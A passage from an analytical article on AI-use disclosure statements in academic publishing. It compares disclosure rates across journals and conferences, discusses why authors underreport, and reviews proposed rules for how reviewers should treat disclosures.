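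Medical education shows much the same pattern. In *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals*, Ans, Maggio and colleagues (2026) found AI statements in 51 of 2,046 research articles from the first half of 2025, or 2.5%. Most statements reported editing or transcription. Authors took responsibility for the result in only 13 statements, none of which described a concrete check. Ans and colleagues call this "safe" disclosure, because authors disclose uncontroversial uses but reveal little about how they worked.

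In *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure*, an interview study in health professions education, most journal editors expected authors to name the AI tool, say what they used it for and take responsibility, but often found these basics missing or in the wrong place.

It matters more that authors don't describe any checks than that they omit the sentence about responsibility. A template could quickly supply that sentence, but readers would learn no more from it than from Elsevier's fixed confirmation.

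One disclosure statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. Submitters state in it that they used a language model to polish the writing, that the model had no role in the ideas or methods, and that they accept full responsibility. Mohapatra and Pruthi ruled out shared authors as the explanation, and the detector Pangram classified the statement itself as AI-generated. The two researchers see a risk of performative disclosure, written to satisfy a rule rather than to inform anyone. The statement could be true of all 95 papers, since polishing is the most common use. But it covers nearly every item in the survey, including responsibility, so a program that checked statements for completeness would rate it among the best.

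### How the ratings relate to ICLR's 2027 lists

Mohapatra and Pruthi recommend sorting tasks by their average rating. Disclosure would be mandatory for tasks rated 3.5 or higher, recommended for those from 2.5 to 3.5, and optional for those below 2.5. Only three tasks fall in the mandatory group: generating synthetic data, developing theory and proposing hypotheses. Disclosure would be recommended for thirteen tasks and optional for five, including editing for readability.

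ICLR's lists for 2027 include 20 of the 21 tasks, sometimes slightly reworded, but divide them differently, with seven on the required list and 13 on the recommended list. They omit finding patterns in data, which ICLR may have counted as part of interpreting results. ICLR also added eight tasks, mostly about mathematics and carrying out the research.

The division closely follows another result of the survey. Eight tasks scored significantly higher than the median-rated task. ICLR requires disclosure for seven of them, all except finding patterns, and for none of the other 13 tasks. ICLR's model statement also shares its structure and examples of checks with the template in the study. The organisers have not explained how they chose which tasks require disclosure, but they seem likely to have used the survey or worked with the same material.

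This would explain why ICLR requires disclosure of translation but only recommends it for drafting. Translation's score of 3.31 was significantly above the median task's, and drafting's score was not. The rule therefore reflects the average opinion of 109 people and may not rest on any principle that separates the two tasks.

ICLR left out the survey's other main result, on human involvement. Code has an average rating of 2.96, but adding the average effect of low involvement would raise it to about 3.45, above translation. By that estimate, code that an agent wrote and nobody checked closely needs disclosure more than a translation does. A list of tasks can't show this unless it also records who did most of the work.

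### Why 0.1% and 64% can both be right

Several other counts fall between these two figures. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, examined 25,114 submissions to 49 BMJ Group journals, which had made a question about AI use compulsory in April 2024. Authors disclosed AI use in 5.7% of the submissions.

| Source | Papers | Period | Where authors disclosed | Rate |
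|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | Articles in leading journals | 2023 to early 2025 | Methods or acknowledgements | 0.1% |
| Ans and colleagues | Medical education articles | Early 2025 | Anywhere in the article | 2.5% |
| Cokyasar | Engineering articles | 2025 | Anywhere outside the references | 3.7% |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | Biomedical submissions | April to November 2024 | Compulsory question | 5.7% |
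| Mohapatra and Pruthi | Accepted EMNLP papers | 2025 | Checklist or paper | 40% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | ICLR submissions | 2026 conference | Dedicated statement in the paper | 64% |

The year matters because disclosure was growing quickly, more than tripling in engineering between 2024 and 2025. The field probably matters even more, since computer scientists adopted these tools early and are comparatively open about using them. ICLR also asked authors to disclose any use, including grammar correction, which many journals exempt.

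Asking authors directly about AI use helps, but it isn't enough. BMJ's question was compulsory, yet the disclosure rate was only 5.7%, while surveys at the time found that 50% to 76% of researchers used AI. Those surveys covered any use in research, so they don't show how many submissions needed a disclosure, but AlFayyad and colleagues reasonably suspect underreporting.

Differences in how the studies define disclosure have a smaller effect. Mohapatra and Pruthi counted statements that the authors had used no AI, while Cokyasar left these out. But 96.5% of the ICLR statements mentioned editing, so few can have denied all use.

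The rows differ from one another in several ways at once, so we can't calculate how much of the gap comes from the field and how much from the request. None of these figures is a compliance rate either, because we don't know how many authors had used AI in a way their venue wanted reported. The AACR figures come closest to one. Its detector flagged 23% of the abstracts submitted in 2024, and *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes a Nature report that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use, although the publisher required it. If that share refers to authors who had used AI, more than three in four did not disclose it.

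### Why authors hold back

Heaton reports that 74% of the more than 2,600 researchers surveyed in 2026 were unclear about what AI use to disclose. The survey prompted Oxford University Press to revise its rules. Only 36% of respondents kept records of their AI use, and 44% worried that disclosing it would harm how others saw their work. One respondent, unsure what to disclose, made sure their AI use was "undetectable".

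In the same survey, 80% said they always cross-checked AI output for reliability. If that is even roughly true, many authors do the checks that readers want to hear about but keep no record of them. They then have little to report at submission, which helps explain why disclosure statements are thin.

Clearer rules would help authors who are confused about them, but not those who worry about how a disclosure will be judged. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, points out that journals rarely say how they will evaluate a disclosure. Authors may fear that a polished paper with an AI statement will score lower, or that reviewers will ask why they did not use AI if they report important findings in awkward English.

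Authors can have a strong incentive to conceal AI use even when disclosing it only slightly lowers their chance of acceptance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disclosure cuts a paper's chance of acceptance from 30% to 27%, and that concealment has a 1% chance of being exposed. Disclosing then loses an author 0.03 acceptances on average, so concealment is worse only if exposure would hurt the author more than losing three accepted papers. Retraction or a ban might well be that bad, but a request for a corrected statement would not be.

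Ans and colleagues cite a 2025 Nature survey in which 17% of mid-career researchers said they had used AI to write part of a paper without disclosing it, and another 47% said they had not done so but would be willing to.

### Does disclosure lower ratings or raise trust?

Experiments support both answers. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* (Li, 2026) cites a controlled experiment in which disclosing AI assistance lowered the average quality ratings of manuscripts and made evaluators disagree more. Both effects were strongest when AI had generated content and weaker for minor editing. Outside academia, Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite a finding by Reif and colleagues that people judged employees helped by AI to be less competent and less motivated than those helped by a person. Niszczota and Conway's experiment on delegating research to a model also found a loss of trust.

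Mohapatra and Pruthi describe a 2026 study in which Akpinar and colleagues showed readers research abstracts with different disclosures. Readers rated abstracts written by a person and edited by a model highest for clarity, and those written entirely by a model lowest for quality and trust. Without a disclosure, readers speculated about where the text came from. Disclosure ended the speculation and increased trust.

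In both experiments on research writing, readers minded AI-generated text much more than AI-edited text. The studies disagree about how readers judge text with no disclosure. If readers assume a person wrote it, disclosing AI use can only lower their opinion. If they already suspect AI, an author who discloses AI editing may look better than one who discloses nothing. The penalty for disclosing edits may therefore shrink as AI use becomes more common.

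So far, the evidence of a penalty for disclosure is stronger for drafting than for editing. Authors probably risk little at most venues by reporting that a model polished their prose, but they probably risk a lower score if they report that it wrote the discussion, even if the text is good. This gives them a reason to disclose editing and omit drafting, which would produce statements much like those Ans and colleagues found.

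The experiment measured ratings rather than editorial decisions, and the evidence from real submissions is indirect. Evanko and Di Natale found that manuscripts with detected AI text were substantially more likely to be rejected before peer review. But this finding concerns detected text rather than disclosure, and weaker papers may contain more AI text.

Disclosure probably disadvantages some authors more than others. Of the 51 medical education articles with statements about AI use, 42 came from countries where English is not the main native language. The four statements that denied any AI use also came from such countries, perhaps because their authors expected to be suspected of it.

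### Rules for the people who read the statement

Li argues that venues have regulated only half of the disclosure process. In 15 policy documents from ten publishers, conferences and advisory bodies, Li found detailed duties for authors but almost nothing on how reviewers should interpret a disclosure. Only Wiley stated that AI use was not grounds for rejection, but in its guidelines for authors, which reviewers may never see. None of the ten had an appeals process specifically for authors who believed a disclosure had counted against them.

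Li proposes four remedies:

1. Reviewer guidelines should state that disclosed AI use is not in itself a reason to reject a paper or lower its score.
2. Reviewers should get guidance on how to read a disclosure, treating it as a sign of openness and judging the work on its merits.
3. The guidance should distinguish writing help from AI used as a research method, and protect authors in both cases unless a reviewer names a specific problem with the work.
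4. Existing complaints procedures should cover disputes about disclosed AI use.

The first remedy, a promise not to count AI use against authors, takes little effort, and most venues could adopt it immediately. But it would contradict the policies of BJPS, which tells authors that heavier AI use makes rejection more likely, and EJIL, which weighs the model's contribution against the authors'. Such venues can at least tell authors in advance which uses count against them, as BJPS does.

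Li's second remedy needs some care, because a disclosure can be relevant to quality. If a model supplied a key step in a proof, reviewers have good reason to check that step closely, and they should score the proof on what they find. Reviewers could follow that instruction more easily than a general request to be fair.

The complaints procedure would probably help least, because a reviewer who dislikes AI can give a low score for "limited originality" without mentioning the disclosure. The author would then have little evidence to show an appeals committee.

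Controlling what reviewers see may work better. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding disclosures of language help during review, because disclosing a translation may reveal that the authors are not native English speakers. Wiley's disclosures go in the cover letter, which only editors see, but Li objects that this also keeps them from readers. A venue could avoid that by showing reviewers only the disclosures about research tasks, such as analysis and code, and then publishing the full statement with the paper.
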